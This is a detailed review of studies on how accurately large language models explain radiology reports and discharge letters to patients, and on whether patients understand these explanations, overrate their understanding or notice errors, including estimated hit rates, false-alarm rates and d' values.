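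That was a real error, and it is a little alarming that two specialists had accepted the answer. Shin and colleagues suggest that such a judge could help experts grade more consistently. But people who read the same argument tend to agree more afterwards even if the argument is wrong, and the study had no comparison group that discussed the cases without the judge's reasons. Reading those reasons should also have pulled the panel towards the judge's grades, which makes the panel's rejection of most of the reported errors more telling.

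### The proposal for a second model

Shin and colleagues recommend against letting these models interpret reports for patients without oversight. They propose a "Dual-Safeguard" system, in which one model writes the answer and a second, such as Gemini 2.5, checks it for hallucinations and omissions. If the second model finds a problem, an expert reviews the answer before the patient sees it.

The panel's results give a rough idea of how this would work. Out of 1,200 answers, the experts would review the 121 that the judge had graded 1 or 2. They would find 22 of the 34 inadequate answers, along with 99 good ones. The other 12 inadequate answers, including two with serious errors, would reach patients unreviewed.

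For a hospital, reviewing a tenth of the output to cut inadequate answers by about two thirds seems reasonable, and better than relying on the models' own scores. The estimate may overstate the benefit, since the panel had read the judge's reasons before settling the final grades. The review also requires an expert, which someone using a consumer chatbot at home doesn't have.

### Whether the patient's age and sex mislead the model

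A chatbot connected to someone's medical records will usually know their age and sex, and perhaps their race and insurance. Shin and colleagues report that adding these four details made the answers worse, which they call the "Metadata Paradox". The share of inadequate answers rose from about 8.7% to 9.5%. The odds of an inadequate answer rose by a factor of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.24, which barely excludes no effect. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Grok, 0.1 for GPT-4o mini and 1.3 for Claude, but no single drop was statistically significant.

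The paper also reports that 317 of the 6,000 answers went from accurate to inadequate when the models received the extra details. Improvements in other answers offset most of these losses. The accuracy figures imply a net loss of about 48 accurate answers, so roughly 269 must have gone from inadequate to accurate. For GPT-4o mini, which had the highest rate of worsened answers, 131 got worse and about 129 got better.

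Because so many grades changed in both directions, most of the 317 changes may have little to do with demographics. Any addition to a prompt can alter the wording of the reply, and the judge may grade two similar replies differently. A useful control would be to run the same prompt twice, or add an irrelevant detail, and count how many grades change anyway. Studies of demographic bias rarely include this comparison, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a stress test of several medical and general models, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. That figure also needs a baseline before anyone can attribute the changes to the descriptions.

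The text of individual answers is better evidence that the details can mislead a model. One question was about the location of the patient's "4th rib fx" (fracture), although the report did not confirm any fracture. When Grok was not given the patient's details, it correctly replied that the report did not confirm one. When the details were included, it described how such a fracture heals, "especially at age 87", and added that Medicare should cover the follow-up visits. The answer clearly used the patient's age and insurance, but the question had already assumed a fracture, so the age may only have made the model more likely to accept a false premise.

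Shin and colleagues linked 66% of the worsened answers to the patient's sex and 58% to age, with some linked to both. The models always received the available details together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of sex and age.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Boie and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better calibrated than GPT-4o on exam questions, so newer models' confidence scores may well be more useful for report questions too. Two studies from 2026 test parts of this.

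In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions that physicians had written from the referral, without seeing the report. As with the rib fracture question, the report had no answer for 154 of them. The models had to copy out the passage that answered each question or declare the question unanswerable. They didn't give a confidence score, but declining to answer is a crude way of expressing low confidence.

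The models answered between 12% and 26% of the unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering 11.7%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.6%. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 declined the fewest answerable questions, 5.7%, compared with 12.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No radiologist checked whether the unsupported answers would have misled anyone, and some questions labelled unanswerable may have had an answer.

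Sinha and McDonald then tried to make the models more cautious by adding an example of an unanswerable question to two ordinary examples in the prompt. Across the 13 models, this removed a net 55 false answers, but it also removed 272 answers to questions that the report did answer, and about three quarters of those had been largely correct. Comparing models worked better, though it takes 13 models to answer one question. Keeping an answer only when enough of the other 12 models also answered the question cut false answers by 4 percentage points and raised wrongly declined questions by 1 point.

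The closest test of newer models' stated confidence in radiology uses images instead of reports. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The last three columns give the AUROC for the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of the 20 answers that agreed, and a score that combines agreement with stated confidence.

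| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more useful confidence scores than GPT-4o and, apparently, than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong. But newer models don't always give more useful scores. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models on the ultrasound cases, yet its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These estimates are rough because there were only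 94 cases, and the estimate for GPT-5's stated confidence ranges from 0.61 to 0.83.

These quiz cases were also much harder than most questions about a written report. The models got from a quarter to more than half of the quiz cases wrong, while the radiologists in Seoul found only 2.8% of the report answers inadequate. Even with GPT-5's AUROC of 0.72, a low confidence score on a report question would usually be a false alarm, because so few of the answers are wrong.

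## Do patients understand more, and do they know how much they understand?

Patients who read an AI explanation of a medical report nearly always say it is easier to understand than the original. Tests show that they usually do understand more, although the gain ranges from large to almost nothing. It is much less clear whether they know how much they have understood. In the most detailed figures on radiology reports, confidence rose far more than understanding, but those figures come from only four readers.

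### Two meanings of "understanding"

*Felt understanding* is how well readers think they followed a text. *Tested understanding* is how many questions about it they answer correctly. The two could easily differ for someone who read the plain version of the invented lung report.

Researchers use the word "comprehension" for both tested and self-rated understanding, and the pooled finding that patients understand simplified reports better comes from ratings. *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* (2025) also concludes that simplification improves comprehension. Each of 300 patients in Mainz read one of three versions of a dental X-ray report, but the questionnaire asked only for their opinions, such as whether they could understand the findings without help. On that question the simplest version averaged 1.5 and the original 3.1,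 on a scale where 1 means "do not agree at all". Taken literally, these scores mean that patients found the simplest version the hardest to follow. Somebody probably reversed the scale, perhaps because 1 is the top mark in German schools.

### Patients with cancer in Munich

*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT Reports* (Prucker et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on how patients feel about simplified versions of their own reports. In April and May 2025, Prucker and colleagues enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having a routine follow-up CT scan. They assigned patients alternately to receive either the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. A radiologist checked every simplified report and corrected any errors before the patient saw it.

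According to the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), 80% of patients with simplified reports found them easy to understand, compared with 9% of those with standard reports. The median reading time was two minutes for simplified reports and seven for standard ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a better comprehension rating were about 13 times as high with the simplified report (95% confidence interval 9 to 19).

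But these were all ratings, and the trial's main results don't include a test of what patients thought the scan had found. The patients also knew which kind of text they had, which may have made some of them rate it generously, though that alone would hardly explain a difference between 9% and 80%. The shorter reading time is also ambiguous, because people read faster when a text is clearer or when it contains less.

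The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated factual errors as severe in 4% of the reports and omissions as severe in 4%. Without the review, between four and eight of the 100 patients would have received a report with a severe error or omission, depending on how many reports had both. This is well above the pooled rate of 0.9% for clinically significant errors. Since the patients rated corrected texts, the trial can't show whether they would have found the uncorrected ones less clear.

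Even the corrected texts may have contained some unsupported reassurance. In the university's example, the original report noted "a small pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart). The model explained this and added that it "is a common finding". The quoted part of the report doesn't include that reassurance, and in a patient with cancer such fluid can be a sign that the disease has spread. Yee's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* reproduces the published caption for what seems to be the same example. According to that caption, the text contains no errors.

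### Three lung-screening results

A survey from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) asked people both what a report meant and how clear it was. Serna and colleagues used three real lung cancer screening reports. One was negative, one was negative for cancer but listed complicated incidental findings, and one was suspicious for cancer. ChatGPT wrote a plain version of each, and a radiologist checked it. In July 2025, 1,815 US adults from Prolific, a website for research volunteers, read each original and then its plain version, answering questions after both, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*.

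In *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results*, readers identified the main finding and the next step more accurately after reading the plain version. Most already understood the main finding of the negative report, so that score had little room to improve. Readers improved most clearly at knowing what to do next after the two more complex results, though some still got this wrong. Readers overall also felt more confident about the next step.

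People who rated their own English literacy as low gained the most in tested understanding, and their anxiety fell further than other readers' did. People with low health literacy also became less anxious, but their comprehension didn't improve more than other readers' on every measure, and the sample included few of them. Some of this pattern is expected, because readers who start with low scores have more room to improve.

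Every participant saw the plain version second, and there seems to have been no comparison group that read the original twice, so part of the improvement could come from a second attempt at the same questions. The paper's title, as cited in Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*, refers to "self-reported comprehension", although the questions about findings and next steps had right and wrong answers.

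Anxiety fell for all three results, including the one suspicious for cancer. More people also said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their provider the same day, though this increase was smaller for the suspicious result. When the explanation is accurate, this probably prevents some unnecessary calls, but a patient reassured by an explanation that left out the suspicion of cancer could delay a call they should make.

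### Four readers in Colorado

Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, measured confidence and understanding on the same reports. In October 2023, GPT-4 summarised 30 brain, neck and spine reports from a Colorado hospital. Four volunteers from the health system's patient advisory council read each report, rated their confidence that they understood it and wrote down what they thought was its main point. They then did the same for the summary. The researchers compared each answer with a radiologist's.

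| Share of responses | Original report | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of understanding | 26% | 98% | +72 points |
| Main point matched the radiologist's | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| Confidence minus understanding | −34 points | +24 points | |

The readers were underconfident with the original reports, since they often identified the main point but doubted that they had understood. With the summaries, their understanding improved, but their confidence rose about five times as much, leaving them overconfident. Sunshine and colleagues present the two increases together as good news.

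The comparison is loose, because "confident" includes people who were only somewhat confident, and a reader can follow most of a report but pick out a different main point. The published totals allow a firmer calculation. After the summaries, 32 responses missed the radiologist's main point. At most four of all the responses lacked a confident rating (one neutral, one unconfident and two blank). Therefore at least 28 responses, or almost one in four, were confident but missed the main point.

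For the original reports, the same calculation gives between 0 and 31 confident misreadings, because all, some or none of the 31 confident responses could have been among the 71 that matched. The totals therefore don't show whether the summaries increased the number of confident misreadings.

After the summary, the reader's account of the main point became less detailed or moved further from the radiologist's in seven of the 119 responses (6%). It improved in 27 and stayed the same in 62. The paper doesn't account for the other 23.

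The summaries may have caused some of the mismatches. Four neuroradiologists each rated all 30 summaries, and in 18% of their ratings they marked an important finding as underemphasised. One summary referred to a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, as "a smaller artery in your neck". A reader could understand that phrase and still miss why the radiologist had mentioned the artery.

Four readers can establish very little about patients in general. The study has about 120 responses, but each reader gave a quarter of them, and a reader's habits affect all of their answers. The 31 confident responses to the original reports could nearly all have come from one reader, since each gave about 30 responses in total. The significance tests apparently treated every response as independent. If they had treated each reader as one data point, even a shift in the same direction by all four would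 not have been significant, because that would happen by chance one time in eight.

The volunteers were also 55 or older, three of them had degrees, and the reports concerned other people. Sunshine and colleagues expect that the volunteers understood the original reports better than average patients would. The volunteers always read the summary second, as in the UCSF survey, so some of the 14-point gain may be due to rereading.

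### Larger tests with hospital documents

Three larger studies tested readers on clinical documents and avoided the rereading problem, because nobody read both versions of the same text.

In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) simplified one brain MRI report using the newest model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, and a prompt that a patient might well type: "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" They randomly assigned 803 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read either the original or the simplified version, then quizzed them.

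*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested hospital discharge summaries, which record why a patient was admitted, what happened and what should follow. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 553 patients of Duke University's health system each read four summaries of other people's stays. According to 2 Minute Medicine, two were in the original wording and two had been rewritten in plain language by GPT-4.

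Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, wrote a fictional discharge letter in Italian and had GPT-4 rewrite it. In 2023, they recruited 341 adults online and assigned each to read one version based on whether their age was odd or even. Nobody edited the AI version, so it is closer to what a patient gets from a chatbot at home.

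| Study | Tested: original | Tested: AI version | Felt: original | Felt: AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarifi and colleagues (means) | 5.61 of 7 | 5.78 of 7 | – | – |
| Kumar and colleagues (means) | 1.9 of 4 | 3.1 of 4 | 12.6 of 16 | 14.9 of 16 |
| Bert and colleagues (medians) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The gain in the MRI study was only 2.4 percentage points, surprisingly small given the enthusiastic ratings in Munich. One reason may be that 82% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and those who read the original already scored 80%. Participants also earned only 25 cents each, which may not have encouraged careful reading. Anxiety was about the same in both groups, unlike in the UCSF survey.

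In the Duke study, tested understanding rose by 30 percentage points. Felt understanding rose by about 14 points as a share of its maximum. A separate confidence score rose from 4.3 to 6.3, which is 25 points if the maximum is 8, as the scoring method implies. (One of the team's slides gives the maximum as 12.) Readers gained at least as much in knowledge as in confidence, the reverse of the Colorado result. The Duke sample was more than a hundred times as large as Colorado's, so its result is better evidence, and it suggests that a simplified document need not inflate confidence, at least when the simplification is good.

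It also casts some doubt on the idea that original documents make readers cautious. Patients who read the original discharge summaries rated their understanding at 79% of the maximum but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A rating of 79% isn't a prediction of 79% correct answers, so this doesn't prove overconfidence, but these readers were evidently less cautious about their understanding than the four in Colorado. Patients spent about half as long on the plain versions (158 seconds instead of 324) and still learned more, so the faster reading in Munich was not necessarily a bad sign.

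The patients who might benefit most from plain summaries were more likely to drop out of the Duke study. Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, 486 did not finish, and 2 Minute Medicine reports that the dropouts were disproportionately Black and less educated. In the team's preliminary analysis, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the original summaries, after adjustment for other measures of health literacy, and 0.22 points lower on the plain versions.

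### What readers still miss

In Turin, Bert and colleagues found higher scores on every question except the one about the date of the follow-up appointment, where the difference could be due to chance. They got the same result in a second study, with 791 medical and nursing students. In the first study, readers' median rating of their ability to follow the instructions without further explanation rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, even though they were not clearly better at finding the date of their follow-up appointment.

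Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, found small gains on a related topic, how to prevent complications. They compared standard discharge letters with patient letters from GPT-4, using standardised patients (people trained to play the part of a patient) as readers. The share of points on this topic that readers reported in full rose only from 26.7% to 29.9% with the GPT-4 letter, according to *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding*. Even with that letter, they did not know 37.3% of the key information on the topic.

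For the imaginary patient with the lung nodule, the equivalent is knowing why the scan in six months matters. A high average score on a comprehension test could easily hide a failure on that one question.

### General health texts

Other experiments tested summaries of medical research, which do not concern the reader personally. They usually compared AI summaries with ones written by people, which are harder to improve on than a technical original.

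*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared the published plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts with summaries by GPT-4, which wrote six for each abstract, each from a different instruction. The 150 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, didn't know who or what had written each summary. They rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity and coherence, but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. Standard readability formulas scored the AI summaries as easier to read, so neither the formulas nor the participants' ratings revealed the difference in comprehension. A second test, in which participants wrote down what they remembered, found no significant difference.

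Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) found no such gap when people checked the AI's work. Their randomised trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, used summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. In September 2025, 453 adults read either three published summaries or three that ChatGPT had drafted and people had verified. Average comprehension was 89.0% for the human-written summaries and 88.9% for the AI-assisted ones, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two percentage points either way. Trust ratings were also similar.

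The human check may explain why the two results differ, because it found numerical errors in the AI drafts that the team corrected before the trial. But the questions may have been too easy to show a modest difference, since participants in the Cochrane trial rated their own English at 7 out of 10 or better and scored close to 90% with either version. ChatGPT had probably also improved since GPT-4.

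### Whether readers' confidence matches their scores

Average scores and average ratings can both rise without the same people being right and confident, so measuring whether readers' confidence matches their accuracy requires a confidence rating for each answer. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) collected these ratings in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. The Google team used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short texts on subjects from law to medicine, and 4,563 people answered questions about the originals, the simplified versions or both.

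Readers' accuracy rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the simplified texts, while their confidence rose by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. Accuracy rose most for the biomedical articles, by 14.6 percentage points. But confidence rose significantly in more subject areas than accuracy did, so in some subjects readers became surer without clearly understanding more. The main results include only averages, so we can't tell from them how often a "very confident" answer was wrong.

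Guo and colleagues compared individual readers' ratings with their test scores. When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation easier to understand, the reader's score was about four percentage points higher on average. The ratings therefore helped predict how well readers understood a summary, but not well enough to identify which readers had misunderstood it.

The participants who called themselves experts on a topic did worst. They got all three questions wrong in 51% of their 134 responses, which Guo and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Some of them may also have been answering without reading. Random clicking on four-option questions would produce three wrong answers about 42% of the time. The researchers had already excluded anyone with medical training, and only 34% of all responses passed the study's stricter checks on attention and completion time.

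## Can patients tell when an explanation is wrong?

Patients can probably catch an error that contradicts what they know about their own lives, but they are much less likely to notice that a warning about cancer is missing. The evidence is indirect because nobody seems to have planted errors in AI explanations of medical reports and asked patients to find them. In the closest experiments, lay readers judged AI answers to general health questions. They doubted 13% to 59% of the wrong or questionable answers, and some of the right ones.

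### What a reader would need to notice an error

To notice an error, a reader has to compare the explanation with something else, such as their memory, the original report or what they know about medicine. The table shows what would expose each kind of error, though its last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Error in the explanation | What would expose it | Would a patient notice? |
|---|---|---|
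| Wrong side or body part | The patient's own symptoms | Usually, if the problem can be felt |
| Wrong history, such as an operation that never happened | The patient's memory | Usually |
| Invented comparison with an earlier scan | The patient's memory, or the original report | Yes, if there was no earlier scan |
| Two statements that contradict each other | The explanation itself | With careful reading |
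| Misread medical term | The original report and a dictionary | With some effort |
| Changed severity | The original report | Only by comparing the two texts |
| Dropped hedge | The original report and some medical knowledge | Seldom |
| Omitted finding | The original report, checked line by line | Seldom |

Patients may not notice even when an explanation names the wrong side of the body. Someone with a sore left knee will notice if the explanation describes the right knee. But a 7 mm lung nodule causes no pain, so the imaginary patient with the chest CT would have no reason to object if the explanation put it in the wrong lung.

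To notice the missing caveat in that example, the patient would have to find "cannot exclude early malignancy" in the impression, know that malignancy means cancer, and realise that "probably a scar" does not give the same warning. This is feasible with a report of a few lines but harder with a full page of terminology. Patients who tap a result in a connected app may never open the report.

A patient who reads only the explanation cannot detect an omission, and omissions seem to be among the most common errors. In the stress test by Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini also often lost changes in severity and certainty, errors that patients have little chance of noticing. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* likewise lists lost nuance and poorly conveyed uncertainty among the risks of simplification.

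### What patients notice in their own records

Patients find mistakes in what clinicians write about them. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems in 2017 about their visit notes, which clinicians write after an appointment. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. About 42% of those people considered the worst mistake serious.

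Bell and colleagues asked patients to describe the most serious mistake and classified 356 mistakes that patients had called very serious. Some descriptions fitted two categories.

| Kind of mistake | Share of the 356 descriptions |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% |
| Medical history | 23.9% |
| Medicines or allergies | 14.0% |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% |
| Notes about the wrong patient | 6.5% |
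| Wrong side of the body | 3.4% |

Patients can check most of these errors from memory. One person's notes recorded a lung cancer they had never had, and a woman's notes referred to her left testicle. A pianist had gone to the doctor about hand pain, but the notes recorded that there was none.

Mistakes about test results are closer to the errors a radiology explanation might contain, but they made up only a twelfth of the total. Some patients caught them by comparing documents. One noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the detailed report listed three, a difference that changed the treatment. Another had been advised to end a pregnancy because the sac was said to measure 25 mm with no embryo visible, then found that the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. So some patients can make the comparison that would reveal a wrong explanation, at least when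 the discrepancy is a number.

Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 26% reported a mistake, compared with 12% of those with a high school education or less. The less educated patients were still less likely to report a serious mistake after adjustment for the number of notes read. They may therefore be the least likely to notice a mistake in a plain explanation, even though they need one most.

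Patients can also notice that something is missing if they know it should be there. One of Bell's respondents had told the clinician about episodes of very low blood pressure and found no mention of them in the note. But patients don't know in advance what a scan has found. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, and most of the 79 described incorrect information. Fewer described missing information, mostly about appointments.

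None of these surveys can show what share of errors patients catch. Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the records, and only 22% of the people they invited responded. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12%) found errors, but for privacy reasons the researchers could not find out how many errors the records contained. The 12% could mean that patients missed many errors or that the records contained few.

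### Hits and false alarms

Measuring how well readers detect errors requires two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong explanations that a reader doubts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct explanations that they doubt. A reader who doubts every explanation has a hit rate of 100%, but their false alarm rate is also 100%, so their doubt doesn't distinguish wrong explanations from correct ones.

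Suppose patients read 1,000 explanations, of which 72 are wrong, matching the 7.2% error rate that Alabed and colleagues estimated. Suppose also that they doubt 40% of the wrong explanations and 20% of the right ones, both rates invented for this illustration.

| | Reader doubts it | Reader accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation is wrong | 29 | 43 | 72 |
| Explanation is right | 186 | 742 | 928 |
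| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The readers are twice as likely to doubt a wrong explanation as a right one, yet only 29 of their 215 doubts (13%) are justified. They also accept 43 wrong explanations. In general, if $e$ is the share of explanations that are wrong, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of doubts that are justified is

$$\frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}$$

As with an LLM judge's flags, this share falls as errors become rarer. Clinically significant errors occur at a rate of about 9 per 1,000 explanations. If only those count, the same readers would have around 4 justified doubts and 198 unjustified ones per 1,000 explanations. An unjustified doubt can be harmless if the patient just asks the doctor a quick question, but it can also lead the patient to dismiss a correct warning.

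Telling people to be more suspicious raises both rates. Psychologists separate a reader's ability to detect errors from their general willingness to doubt with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the reader cannot tell wrong explanations from right ones. The readers in the illustration have a $d'$ of about 0.6. If they became suspicious enough to doubt 60% of the wrong explanations, without getting better at detecting errors, they would also doubt about 37% of the right ones. In total, they would doubt 43 wrong explanations and about 340 right ones.

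### Tests with wrong answers to health questions

Some studies have tested error detection in medical documents, but they relied on doctors or language models to find the errors, so they can't show what patients would have noticed. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) planted errors in clinical notes and had language models and two doctors read them. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists and general practitioners checked the AI versions before patients saw them and judged 10.5% potentially misleading. Proff and colleagues also left the search for errors to radiologists.

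Three experiments with health questions do make it possible to estimate hits and false alarms. In the most recent, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot conversations in August 2025. Each was about one of five common problems, and the advice was wrong in five of the 15. Participants rated whether the advice was accurate.

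| Wrong advice about | Doubted it | Neutral | Believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| All five | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Participants also doubted 14% of the correct advice. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 explanations in the illustration, readers would doubt about 42 wrong explanations and 126 correct ones.

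Most people rejected the heartburn answer, which told the user to ignore the symptom and said heartburn is never dangerous. The headache answer was "probably just eye strain or dehydration," with advice to rest and drink water. More than a third of participants believed it, perhaps because it was mild and plausible. The explanation "probably a scar left by an old infection" is much more like the headache answer.

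In Denecke and Gabarron's study, wrong advice about chest pain was among the hardest to detect. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that wrong reassurance is easier to detect for well-known dangers such as chest pain. They decided which advice was wrong without asking a clinician. Everyone also read the conversations in the same order, so participants may have become more critical as they went along.

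*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to real health questions, such as that cold air and dairy products cause pneumonia. Thirty people in the UK without medical training each judged 50 answers and marked any hallucinations they found. About three quarters of the answers in the full collection were wrong.

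The paper gives overall accuracy and "macro-recall", which is the average of the hit rate and the share of right answers that readers accepted. Together with the share of wrong answers, these are enough to work out both rates. For short questions based on articles from a health website, where 74.8% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 0.67 and macro-recall 0.75:

$$0.748\,h + 0.252\,(1-f) = 0.67 \qquad \frac{h + (1-f)}{2} = 0.75$$

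The calculation gives a hit rate of about 59% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. For questions about medicines, it gives 55% and 33%. For longer questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, it gives 47% and 39%, which is hardly better than guessing. These figures are estimates because the calculation assumes that the answers people judged had the same mix of right and wrong as the full collection.

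The planted errors, or hallucinations, included answers that were not false but strayed from the question. For example, someone who asked what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum was told only to be careful because they can cause damage. A reader could reasonably accept that as unhelpful but true. People with medical training did better overall but also struggled with the longer questions, so some of the difficulty probably came from the material.

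The most trusting readers were those in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in *NEJM AI*. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers divided the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. They then ran three experiments with 100 participants each. In one, the 96 participants who passed the checks each read ten answers without knowing where they came from.

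| Source of the answer | Considered valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers therefore rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, and they rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary by the same team, warns of a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice".

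That is somewhat too strong. The experiment is good evidence that lay readers favor clear writing, but weaker evidence that they accept dangerous advice. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have contained no error that any physician was sure of. The doctors' answers were also a low standard for comparison, because they were quick forum replies, sometimes with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers.

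Here are the approximate rates from all three experiments:

| Experiment | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, short questions | 59% | 9% | 1.6 |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 58% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, medicines | 55% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Shekar and colleagues (low and high accuracy) | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, longer questions | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |

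Shekar and colleagues' participants could tell wrong answers from right ones about as well as Agarwal and colleagues' participants, who judged answers about medicines, but they doubted far fewer answers, both right and wrong. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues told participants to look for hallucinations, while Shekar and colleagues only asked for their opinion. Patients at home are more like Shekar's participants in this respect.

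In other ways, patients with real reports have an advantage over the participants in these experiments, who were only imagining the problem. Patients know their own history, have the original text, and have a reason to read carefully. But the experiments included no source document, so none of them tested whether readers notice when an explanation leaves out a finding or a hedge. The rates in the table are probably too optimistic for these omissions.

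### When an AI misjudges a radiology report

One large experiment did use radiology reports, though the AI did not explain them in plain language. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) had 4,302 people on Mechanical Turk each read a sentence from a report about the ear, with the sentences around it, and decide whether it described something normal or abnormal. One example was "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two of the small bones in the ear).

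In a 2019 experiment, participants judged sentences alone, with an AI's suggestion, or with a suggestion and the reason for it, given as a list of the words that had influenced the AI most, such as "normal" and "clear". The AI was a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs. One version was right 89% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version was right 70% of the time. At least three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

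The majority answer among people working alone was right about 82% of the time. For the sentences that people working alone had judged correctly, the odds of a right answer were about ten times as high when the AI's suggestion was right as when it was wrong. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called *overreliance*, and it could evidently happen even on sentences that most people could have understood without help. Part of the difference in odds may arise because the AI tended to fail on harder sentences.

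Giving reasons had more encouraging results. The table shows how often the majority was right about the sentences that people got wrong when working alone.

| AI's suggestion | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 89% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The AI's reasons sometimes made its errors obvious. It might call a sentence abnormal because of the words "left" or "cochlear nerve", and a reader without medical training can see that "left" is not a symptom. But 50% is no better than chance, and the comparison probably rests on only about 50 majority decisions.

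A language model's reasons are unlikely to expose its mistakes so clearly. It writes a fluent argument instead of listing the words that influenced it, and that argument can be just as plausible for a wrong answer as for a right one. Genc and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to systems such as ChatGPT.

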